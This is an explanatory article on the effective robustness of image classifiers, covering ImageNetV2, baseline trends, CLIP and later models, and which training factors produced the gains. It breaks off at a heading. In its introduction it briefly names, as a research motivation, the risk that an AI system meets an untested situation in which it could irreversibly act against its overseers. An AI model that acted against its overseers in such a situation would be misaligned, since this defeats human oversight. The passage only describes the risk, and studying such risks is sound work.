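# Effective robustness of large pretrained models and what drives it

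## What is effective robustness, and how is it measured?

Effective robustness measures how much more accurate a machine learning model is on unfamiliar data than ordinary models that are equally accurate on familiar data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Most of the research still concerns images.

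Data from the same source as a model's training set are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD), so both labels are relative to a particular training set. The difference between the sources is called a distribution shift. Some researchers create shifts by computer, adding noise or blur to existing pictures. A natural distribution shift comes from differences in how people collected real data, such as different photographers, different backgrounds, or paintings in place of photographs.

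Almost no method made models much more robust to natural shifts until 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learns from web images by matching them to their captions. CLIP lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar images than earlier models had, and researchers have argued since about why. One possible cause is broad pretraining, which means training on large, general data before adapting the model to a task. The cause also matters for AI safety, because developers can observe an AI system only in situations they can set up or wait for. A situation in which the system could irreversibly succeed in acting against its overseers may look different from all of those. Whether broad pretraining would make such a situation familiar to the system depends partly on what produced CLIP's gains on ordinary test sets.

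### The 2019 replication of ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its best-known version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. For most of the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers on one fixed set of ImageNet test images, and many suspected that the classifiers had adapted to those particular images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a new test set with the original procedure. They searched Flickr, as the makers of ImageNet had, and kept to images from a similar period. They then paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the images that showed a given category. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. For each category, the team estimated the distribution of selection frequencies among the original test images and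 drew ten new images to match it. The resulting 10,000 images are the standard version of ImageNetV2.

Every model tested did worse on the new test set. The average loss was 11.8 percentage points of top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's first guess is the correct label. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. These drops are too large to be chance, since 10,000 images fix a model's accuracy to within about one point. Adaptation to the old test images is also an unlikely explanation, because the newest models came out of the longest tuning on those images and should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking of models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with 1.11 points on the new one, so more accurate models tended to lose less.

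The remaining explanation was the images themselves. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. On images that at least 70% of workers had picked, the average loss in accuracy shrank to 3.2 points. On the ten most frequently picked images per category, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. Scores thus moved by 14 points because of a data-cleaning choice that few readers of a paper would notice.

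People seem not to share the difficulty. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which human accuracy on ImageNetV2 was similar to human accuracy on the original images. (Recht and colleagues ran a human test of their own, with a similar outcome, but only on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures.)

However, researchers disagree about how much of the 12-point loss is due to the models. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the loss to the matching step. About ten workers judged each image, so each measured selection frequency depended partly on chance. The paper compares this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as coins rigged to always land heads, but they are still fair. Similarly, the Flickr candidates were an unfiltered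 pool, so their high scores were more often due to luck. When Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new judgements per image, workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7% of the time, whereas the 2019 measurements had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of an 11.7-point loss remained unexplained.

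Labelling may be a second cause of the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2. ImageNet gives each picture one correct label, but a photograph of a desk may also show a lamp. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) relabels ImageNetV2 and reports two valid labels for 23.85% of the images and more than two for 24.03%. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the accuracy loss to ImageNetV2 having more multi-label images than the original.

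So the raw size of the ImageNetV2 gap is unreliable. Effective robustness is less affected by this problem, because it compares models on the same pair of test sets, and a test set that is harder for every model lowers the accuracy expected of all of them. The dispute is a bigger problem for the idea, which Taori and colleagues adopt, that an ideal model would score about the same on both sets. If some of the new images have less clear labels, no model should be expected to close the gap completely.

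### The test sets

Five test sets recur in this research, and ImageNetV2 is the mildest of them. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) treats all five as natural shifts from ImageNet.

| Test set | Contents | ImageNet categories covered |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New Flickr photographs, collected by the original procedure | 1,000 |
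| ImageNet-R | Renditions: paintings, sculptures, patterns and other stylised versions of objects | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 1,000 |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of real objects against random backgrounds, from random angles and in random positions | 113 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that one particular network, ResNet-50, got wrong | 200 |

When a test set covers only some of the categories, researchers compute ID accuracy on those categories alone, so that both accuracies are measured on the same task.

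ImageNet-A contains only pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified, so its scores follow a different pattern from those on the other test sets. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 categories. Above ResNet-50's level, scores rise by at least 8 points for every extra point on ImageNet. A single straight line does not fit this pattern, so Taori and colleagues fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50, and other researchers often leave ImageNet-A out.

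### Why the raw gap misleads

Ranking models for robustness by OOD accuracy alone can be misleading, as Taori and colleagues show with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second has higher OOD accuracy, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first, and most people would call the first more robust.

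Comparing the gaps is not much better, because the gap shrinks as models improve, even if they handle the shift no differently. AlexNet, at 56.5% on ImageNet, loses 12.5 points on ImageNetV2. Based on the 2020 data, we would expect a model at 88.3% to lose 8.6 points, simply because it is a better classifier. Someone who trained a bigger network with a new robustness technique might therefore credit the technique for a narrower gap that higher ImageNet accuracy alone would have produced.

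Models can be compared fairly because OOD accuracy rises predictably with ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested 204 existing ImageNet models in 213 conditions. They plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, on rescaled axes, for the 78 models trained without extra data or special robustness methods. The points fell along a straight line, called the baseline trend, which accounted for essentially all of the variation on ImageNetV2 (r² of 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

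Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, then trained more than 3,000 models to test how far the regularity extends. For the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, they fitted a line to 219 models, with an r² of 0.996. They found similar lines for satellite photographs taken in later years and, less tightly, for wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours (which labels a picture like the training pictures it most resembles) fell on the same line as modern deep networks. Changing a network's size or settings, stopping its training early or giving it a random fraction of the data moved it along the line but not off it. The regularity weakens or vanishes on some shifts, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, and Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data can even reverse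 it.

None of this follows from the classical theory, which only bounds the difference between ID and OOD accuracy by a measure of distance between the two distributions. Within that bound, models with the same ID accuracy could have very different OOD accuracies.

Recht and colleagues offered a toy model of how a line could arise. Give every image a difficulty, and let difficulty in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Give every model one number, its skill s, and let it classify an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1. Averaged over the test set, the model's accuracy is

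Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

The probit transform undoes Φ and leaves (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), a linear function of the skill s. The same holds on a second test set with its own μ and σ, so the transformed accuracies on the two sets fall on a line with slope √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and intercept (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). A harder second test set has a larger μ₂, which lowers the line. The main assumption is that a single skill number governs accuracy on both test sets. A model with a separate skill for the shifted images would lie above the line. Recht and colleagues warn against reading this account as the true explanation.

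The version that Miller and colleagues proved shows the role of training data more clearly. They consider two classes of points in a space with a large number of dimensions, d, and classifiers that separate the classes with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ, and pushes the classes in a random direction. If a classifier's training carried no information about that direction, its probit-transformed accuracies before and after the shift lie close to a line with slope α/γ, and the deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining on other data could supply this information, which could place the pretrained model above the line.

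### The formula

The stretched axes use the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of being right:

logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) ).

An accuracy of 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and a logit of 0. At 75%, the odds are 3 to 1 and the logit is 1.10, and at 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 and the logit is 2.20. The logit spreads out accuracies near 100%, where going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors. A straight line fitted on the logit scale also never predicts an accuracy above 100%. The probit has nearly the same effect, and Miller and colleagues report precise linear fits with either. The expit function converts a logit back into an accuracy.

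To build the baseline, researchers take a set of ordinary models, measure each on the ID and the OOD test set, convert all the accuracies to logits and fit a straight line by linear regression. In the notation of Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, the fit yields a slope w and an intercept b, and the OOD accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with ID accuracy x is

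β(x) = expit( w · logit(x) + b ).

The effective robustness of a model is then whatever it achieves beyond this:

effective robustness = acc_ood − β(acc_id).

An ordinary model has an effective robustness of about zero, and a negative value means that the model does worse on the shifted data than we would expect from its in-distribution (ID) accuracy.

With made-up values of w = 1 and b = −0.6, the slope leaves the odds unchanged and the intercept multiplies them by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. For an ordinary model with 75% ID accuracy, the odds go from 3 to 1 down to about 1.65 to 1, which is 62.2% OOD accuracy. At 90% ID accuracy, they go from 9 to 1 down to about 4.9 to 1, which is 83.2% OOD accuracy.

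Suppose a model has 75% ID accuracy and 69% OOD accuracy. Its raw gap is 6 points, and its effective robustness is 69 − 62.2 = 6.8 points, where 62.2% is the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model with 75% ID accuracy. A second model with 90% ID accuracy and 83.2% OOD accuracy has a similar raw gap of 6.8 points, but its effective robustness is zero because an ordinary model with 90% ID accuracy is also expected to reach 83.2% OOD accuracy.

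Effective robustness is measured in percentage points of OOD accuracy, so the highest value a model can reach depends on where it starts. In the illustration, a perfect OOD score would give the model at 75% an effective robustness of 37.8 points, but the one at 90% only 16.8. The result also depends on which models define the baseline and which test set counts as ID. Shi and colleagues showed that the choice of ID test set can reverse a comparison between models with different training data.

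A technique can also increase a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both ID and OOD data. This happens when OOD accuracy falls by less than the line predicts from the drop in ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the model's OOD accuracy with the technique minus its OOD accuracy without it. A technique is useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

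### What earlier techniques achieved

By 2020 researchers had many methods for making classifiers more robust, and 86 of the models Taori and colleagues collected used one. Some used adversarial training, in which a model is trained on images that an algorithm has subtly altered to fool it. Others used data augmentation, which adds distorted or blended copies of the training images, or changes to the network itself.

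These methods made almost no difference on ImageNetV2. A plain ResNet-50 had an effective robustness of −0.8 points. The score was −1.1 with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another; −0.5 with AugMix, which mixes several distortions of the same image; and +0.7 with DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through a deliberately damaged network. Differences of this size are hard to tell from the ordinary scatter around the line. Models with larger scores tended to have lower ImageNet accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on motion-blurred images reached +1.5, but its ImageNet accuracy was 67.5%, against 76.1% for the plain network, so it still got fewer ImageNetV2 images right.

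Robustness to computer-made distortions was also a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among models outside the baseline, the correlation was only 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Many of the techniques improved the kind of robustness their inventors had tested, but not other kinds.

Adversarial training did better on effective robustness in a video test, where a model must classify every one of a run of nearly identical frames correctly. On one such set, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness, so the plain network was the better choice even there.

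Training on larger and more varied data was the one approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it helped only a little. The highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2, 2.1 points, came from a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000. Networks first trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5. A very large network trained with 300 million extra images from JFT-300M, Google's internal collection, reached 1.1, meaning it lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. More data alone was not enough, since another network trained on JFT-300M scored −0.2. Effective robustness also did not change when Taori and colleagues randomly shrank the ImageNet training set.

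Some models had higher effective robustness on ImageNet-R, the set of renditions. DeepAugment combined with AugMix reached 11.2 points. An adversarially trained network with extra layers for removing noise reached 22.7, and its relative robustness was also positive, at 5.7 points. The highest score, 29.1, came from a model trained on extra data, though other models trained on extra data scored near zero or below. Taori and colleagues cautioned that the Instagram and JFT-300M collections may contain drawings and paintings, and that nobody outside the companies that owned them knew how many.

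## How much of the accuracy gap did CLIP and its successors close?

Before CLIP, no model that Taori and colleagues tested beat the baseline trend on ImageNetV2 by more than 2.1 points. CLIP beat it by about 6 points in 2021, and its lead was several times larger on sketches and objects in unusual positions. Later models of the same kind score much higher than CLIP, but their higher ImageNet accuracy accounts for all of their improvement on ImageNetV2.

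### How CLIP learns and classifies

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web, each with its accompanying text. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that an image's embedding lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, describes the task as finding each image's caption among 32,768 randomly sampled ones.

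Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, write out the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of image-caption pairs, the loss for matching captions to images is

L = −Σᵢ ln( exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ).

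The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image i, so the loss is zero only if all these probabilities are 1. A second term does the same in reverse, matching images to captions, and CLIP's loss is the average of the two. The model also learns τ, which sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. If τ were 0.01, for example, an image whose similarity is 0.30 with its own caption and 0.27 with another would get odds of e³, about 20 to 1, for the right one. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because the model learns by telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. OpenAI first tried training the model to produce the caption from the image, but the contrastive version was 4 to 10 times more efficient at reaching a given accuracy on ImageNet.

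To classify a picture, a user writes one sentence per category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder embeds each sentence, and the model picks the category whose sentence is most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the categories. Users can change the categories just by writing new sentences, although OpenAI found that accuracy can depend on the wording.

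### The 2021 results

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) compares the best CLIP model with a standard ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both get 76.2% on ImageNet, so the comparison holds in-distribution accuracy fixed.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
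| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

If the ResNet-101 lies on the baseline trend, the accuracy difference between it and CLIP on each test set is CLIP's effective robustness there. On ImageNetV2, where models follow the trend most closely, CLIP loses 6.1 points of accuracy, about half the ResNet's 11.9. Fang and colleagues report these drops as 6 and 12 points.

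The ImageNet-A figure overstates CLIP's advantage. The test set is defined by the mistakes of ResNet-50, and the ResNet-101 is a deeper version of that network, so it tends to fail on the same pictures. ImageNet-R is an easier test because it has only 200 categories, so CLIP's 88.9% there doesn't show that it classifies paintings more accurately than photographs.

OpenAI's headline claim was that CLIP closes the "robustness gap" by up to 75%. That figure is an average over seven test sets, the five above and two made from video frames, and results varied widely between them. CLIP closed about 49% of the gap on ImageNetV2 and 69% on ImageNet-Sketch, the two sets that cover all 1,000 categories.

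Some of the gain on the video sets came from better category names. An ImageNet model has no "person" category, so Taori and colleagues counted its predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". CLIP can use "person" as a category name. When Radford and colleagues gave CLIP each test set's own category names, accuracy rose by 26.9 points on one video set and 8.3 on the other, but only 2.3 on ObjectNet. The scores on the other four sets in the table did not change.

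### The successors

Several groups soon trained models in the same way, including Google's ALIGN and BASIC, which Fang and colleagues say share CLIP's robustness. The result also held outside the large companies. Crabbé and colleagues measured 16 zero-shot CLIP models with various network designs and training data, including open models trained on LAION, a public collection of image-caption pairs from the web. For every design, the zero-shot models had the highest effective robustness. Networks that they trained on ImageNet alone typically lost more than half of their accuracy on the shifted sets.

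*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, has the most complete comparison of the larger models. It compares Meta's model with earlier ones, all zero-shot, and includes re-runs of some of SigLIP 2's tests. The last column below is not from the paper; it is an estimate of effective robustness, explained after the table.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet | A | R | Sketch | Effective robustness on V2 |
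|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 76.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 5.9 |
| BASIC (2021) | 85.7 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 85.6 | 95.7 | 76.1 | 4.5 |
| CoCa (2022) | 86.3 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 77.6 | 3.8 |
| LiT-22B (2023) | 85.9 | 80.9 | 87.6 | 90.1 | 96.0 | – | 4.6 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B (2024) | 83.9 | 78.2 | 83.6 | 88.9 | 95.6 | 74.3 | 4.5 |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 77.4 | 4.7 |
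| Perception Encoder (2025) | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 4.5 |

Google trained BASIC, CoCa and LiT-22B on its private data. Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion publicly available pairs, and Bolya and colleagues say it is the first model in over three years to reach this level without Google's data.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are now close to their ceiling. The best models get about 3.5% of ImageNet-R wrong, and BASIC was already near that in 2021. ObjectNet has more room for improvement than the table suggests. The 88.2% in the table is Perception Encoder's accuracy on the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and its accuracy on all 313 categories is 79.0%. Scores on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch have stopped rising, and the best in the table are 80.9% from 2023 and 77.6% from 2022. For ImageNetV2, part of the reason may be that many of its images have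 more than one valid label, and nobody knows how many of the remaining 19 or so points a perfect model would gain.

### How much of the improvement is effective robustness?

Between CLIP and Perception Encoder, accuracy rose by 10.1 points on ImageNetV2, but it also rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet, so the baseline trend is needed to tell how much of the ImageNetV2 gain is effective robustness. Two published points give a rough version of that trend. AlexNet gets 56.5% on ImageNet and 44.0% on ImageNetV2, and Taori and colleagues expect an ordinary model with 88.3% on ImageNet to get 79.7% on ImageNetV2. The line through these points on the logit scale has a slope of 0.914 and an intercept of −0.480. It predicts 64.2% on ImageNetV2 for ResNet-101, which got 64.3%, so the line is good enough for this purpose.

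According to this line, an ordinary model with Perception Encoder's ImageNet accuracy would get 75.7% on ImageNetV2, 11.5 points more than one with CLIP's accuracy. The actual score rose by less than that from CLIP to Perception Encoder, so effective robustness fell from 5.9 to 4.5 points.

The fall is mostly a result of measuring in percentage points, which leave less room near the top. On the logit scale, CLIP's lead over the baseline was 0.27 in 2021 and Perception Encoder's is 0.26. The other models in the table have leads between 0.23 and 0.27. Each of these models therefore has odds of being right on ImageNetV2 about 1.3 times those of an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy, and that factor has hardly changed in four years, even as accuracy has risen.

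The same seems to be true of sketches, though the estimate is less precise because it is based on only one ordinary model, the ResNet-101. If the slope of the baseline is between 0.9 and 1.3, an ordinary model at 85.4% on ImageNet would get 37% to 42% on ImageNet-Sketch. Perception Encoder gets 76.5%, which is 34 to 40 points above the trend, compared with 35 for CLIP. The calculation doesn't work for the other three sets because they cover only some of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, while the comparison lists ImageNet accuracy over all of them.

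Bolya and colleagues read some of their own results more optimistically. They kept the data and training budget fixed in one experiment and changed the training procedure step by step, tracking ImageNet accuracy and a "robustness" score, the average accuracy on ImageNet and the five shifted sets. Doubling the number of pairs in each batch added 0.6 points to ImageNet accuracy and 1.1 to the robustness score. Finishing training on larger images added 0.5 to ImageNet accuracy and 1.4 to the robustness score. They concluded that ImageNet accuracy improves more with data, while robustness can improve with better training techniques.

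However, an average of OOD accuracies can rise faster than ImageNet accuracy with no change in effective robustness. Ordinary models gain at least 8 points on ImageNet-A for each point on ImageNet. At that rate, ImageNet-A alone would add at least 1.3 points to the six-set average for every ImageNet point. The rate must fall for models that already get most of ImageNet-A right, so some of the extra gain could be effective robustness, but the experiment has no baseline to show how much.

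### Models trained without captions

Some large models, such as the one Meta describes in *DINOv3* (2025), learn from images without captions or labels. This training produces no text encoder, so the models can't classify zero-shot as CLIP does. Meta's developers instead froze the DINOv3 network, trained a linear classifier on its outputs using the ImageNet training set, and tested that classifier on the shifted sets. They did the same for SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder.

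DINOv3, which is trained without captions, is more accurate than DINOv2, the previous best model of this type, by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. It matches SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder on the first two datasets. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, it is slightly behind Perception Encoder and ahead of SigLIP 2. It trails both by 0.7 to 0.9 points on ordinary ImageNet, so higher ID accuracy can't explain why it matches or nearly matches them on the other datasets. Captions are therefore not necessary for this level of OOD accuracy.

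These scores are not comparable with the zero-shot ones, because fitting a classifier to ImageNet reduces effective robustness. One very large Google network, ViT-22B, has been tested both ways. *DINOv3* reports that with a classifier fitted to ImageNet, it gets 89.5% on ImageNet, 83.2% on ImageNetV2 and 74.3% on ObjectNet. LiT-22B, the same network combined with a text encoder, gets only 85.9% on ImageNet but 87.6% on ObjectNet. By the rough baseline above, its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is 4.6 points, against 1.8 for the version fitted to ImageNet. Other differences in the test procedures may explain part of this.

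### What the scores measure and what people inferred from them

In tests, models like CLIP lose much less accuracy than ImageNet-trained models when pictures of familiar objects come from a different source. OpenAI went further in 2021 and conjectured that older models "cheat" on benchmarks, like a student who studies only past papers for an exam. It argued that CLIP's scores were "much more representative of its performance in the wild" because CLIP had not trained on the benchmarks.

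The absence of ImageNet training alone doesn't support that conclusion. Radford and colleagues themselves note that a zero-shot model can still exploit a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general, if the test data share it. If cows stand on grass in both the web images and the test images, a model that relies on the grass will do well on the test and fail on a cow in a car park. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the test images were to CLIP, because its training data came from the same web.

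The five test sets are also narrow. They only test classification into ImageNet's everyday categories, and vary only the source, style, background or pose of the pictures. CLIP did far worse on other kinds of task. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that it was only slightly better than random guessing at counting objects and at judging the distance to the nearest car. It got 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which people get 99.75%, and OpenAI said it generalised poorly to images not covered by its training data.

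More recent models still have large weaknesses that the standard test sets don't reveal. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder both score about 96% on ImageNet-R, 0.1 points apart. But when Bolya and colleagues tested them on iNaturalist, where the task is to identify plant and animal species, SigLIP 2 got 31.5% and Perception Encoder 41.1%. On Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from homes around the world, they got 59.3% and 62.3%. Accuracy on iNaturalist is low partly because thousands of species are hard to tell apart even in ordinary photographs, so these scores are weak evidence about effective robustness. They do show that high accuracy on ImageNet-R doesn't guarantee high accuracy on a different task.

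By 2026 the leading general-purpose AI models could also work with images, but they still lost accuracy under shift. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports zero-shot results on 24 visual reasoning tasks, such as counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 92.6% on ID questions and 80.6% on OOD questions, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 87.6% and 73.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 71.3% and 48.7%. ID and OOD refer to the benchmark's own split, and outsiders don't know what the three companies trained on.

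GPT-6 Astra has the smallest raw gap, at 12.0 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 the largest, at 22.6, but the difference mostly reflects their ID accuracy. The odds of a right answer fall by a factor of 2.6 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and by a factor of 3.0 for GPT-6 Astra. Three models are too few to fit a baseline trend, but there is no evidence here that the most accurate model is also the most robust for its accuracy.

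## Which part of CLIP's training produced the gain?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so its test scores alone can't show which difference made it robust. Fang and colleagues listed five candidates: the size of the training set (400 million images), the kinds of images in it, the training captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. They excluded network design because OpenAI had already tried several designs and sizes and found no effect on CLIP's robustness. They concluded that the kinds of images account for nearly all of the gain.

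They argue against dataset size as the cause by citing the earlier finding, by Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues, that models trained on a random fraction of a dataset stay on the same trend line. But a random fraction has the same mixture of images as the whole, so this doesn't rule out that a larger collection helps by adding new kinds of images. Testing the other candidates required new experiments.

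### Captions and labels on the same images

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and category labels. ImageNet has only labels, but many of its photographs come from Flickr, where the uploaders had written titles, descriptions and tags. The team retrieved this text for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images, using the web addresses listed in an old release of ImageNet, and called the resulting set ImageNet-Captions. The text is often only loosely related to the picture. For example, a photograph of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night". But the category name appears somewhere in the text of 94% of the images.

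The team then trained a ResNet-50 in two ways, once on the captions with CLIP's contrastive loss and once on the labels as an ordinary classifier. The caption-trained network was much less accurate on ImageNet, at 31.5% against 48.7%. To compare robustness fairly, we need label-trained networks with similar ImageNet accuracy, and the team had also trained some on random subsets of the images. The table lists the networks in order of ImageNet accuracy.

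| Trained on ImageNet-Captions with | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Captions, with OpenAI's text encoder | 38.3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Labels, 60% of the images | 41.2 | 33.0 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |

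The caption-trained networks do about as well as label-trained ones with the same ImageNet accuracy. They are roughly two points better on ObjectNet and slightly worse on sketches.

Half a million captions may be too few to learn language from, so for the network in the fourth row, Fang and colleagues used the text encoder from OpenAI's finished CLIP, which had learned from all 400 million pairs. They kept it fixed while training a new image encoder on ImageNet-Captions. ImageNet accuracy rose by almost 7 points, but the network stayed on the same trend.

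They also replaced each caption with a sentence made from the label, such as "a photo of a dog". This raised ImageNet accuracy to 50.5%, slightly above the label-trained network, and again left effective robustness unchanged. So most of the words in the Flickr text had made the network worse at ImageNet.

Crabbé and colleagues compared how these caption-trained networks and CLIP models trained on web data represent images. Many of the robust models had outlier features, meaning that a few of the numbers in an image's embedding were far larger than the rest. The networks without effective robustness had none, whether they had trained on ImageNet labels or on ImageNet-Captions. Nobody has shown that outlier features cause robustness. The comparison also suggests that captions change what a network learns, because CLIP models encoded many distinct human concepts even when they had trained on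 ImageNet-Captions, but this didn't make the ImageNet-Captions models robust.

### Removing the text encoder

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP does become robust. They used YFCC-15M, which contains 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. A CLIP model trained on it gets 37.9% on ImageNet and averages 19.9% on the shifted sets.

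Their alternative begins with SimCLR, which trains on images alone. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to give them similar embeddings. The team then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories and kept the images whose captions matched exactly one. This left 1.7 million images, 11% of the set, each with a rough label. They then fine-tuned the SimCLR network on those labels for one pass through the data. The resulting model gets 35.7% on ImageNet and averages 18.8% on the shifted sets, close to CLIP on both.

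The networks in the table above show how much of this is effective robustness. Averaged over the table's four shifted sets, the caption-trained network with 38.3% on ImageNet scores 15.6%, 4.3 points below the YFCC-trained CLIP model at nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. A variant with 35.6% on ImageNet averages 14.1%, 4.7 points below the SimCLR pipeline. Including ImageNet-A in the average widens both gaps. So changing the dataset accounted for 4 to 5 points, and replacing the text encoder with word matching made almost no difference.

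Fang and colleagues accurately describe this pipeline as using no language model, but its labels still come from words that people wrote about their photographs. The experiment shows that a model can become robust without processing whole captions, though it doesn't show that the text is unnecessary.

### Prompts and the contrastive loss

To test the effect of prompts, the team ran a trained CLIP model with more than a hundred combinations of category names and sentence templates. Some runs used OpenAI's templates, some used the bare category name, and some surrounded the name with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate.

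Any model can raise its effective robustness by answering some questions at random. With the made-up baseline from the first section, an ordinary model with 90% ID accuracy has 83.2% OOD accuracy and no effective robustness. If it answered half of the questions at random, its ID accuracy would fall to about 45% and its OOD accuracy to about 41.6%. The baseline predicts only 31.0% OOD accuracy at 45% ID accuracy, so the model would then have an effective robustness of 10.6 points. Fang and colleagues found that the prompts did no better than mixing in random guesses.

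Several popular contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's images, including a newer version of SimCLR, had little or no effective robustness, so a contrastive loss is not enough by itself to produce it.

Their appendix has a partial exception. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image and don't use a contrastive loss, had more effective robustness than the contrastive methods after training on the same images. The gain was much smaller than CLIP's, and the team did not determine its cause, but the result means that the training method can make some difference even when the data stay the same.

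### What the dataset result leaves open

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse" set of training images. Their experiments show that changing the dataset changes robustness, but they never measured diversity or varied one property of the images at a time. ImageNet-Captions and YFCC-15M both consist of Flickr pictures, so the website can't explain the difference in robustness. But YFCC-15M has 32 times as many images, includes objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and didn't go through ImageNet's selection by crowdworkers. The CLIP model trained on it also had a different network design, and the experiments can't separate the effects of these differences.

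Another limit is that the caption-trained networks in these experiments are weak. Most have less than 40% accuracy on ImageNet, and they get only 2% to 5% on sketches, which leaves little room for differences between training methods to show.

### The argument that captions do help

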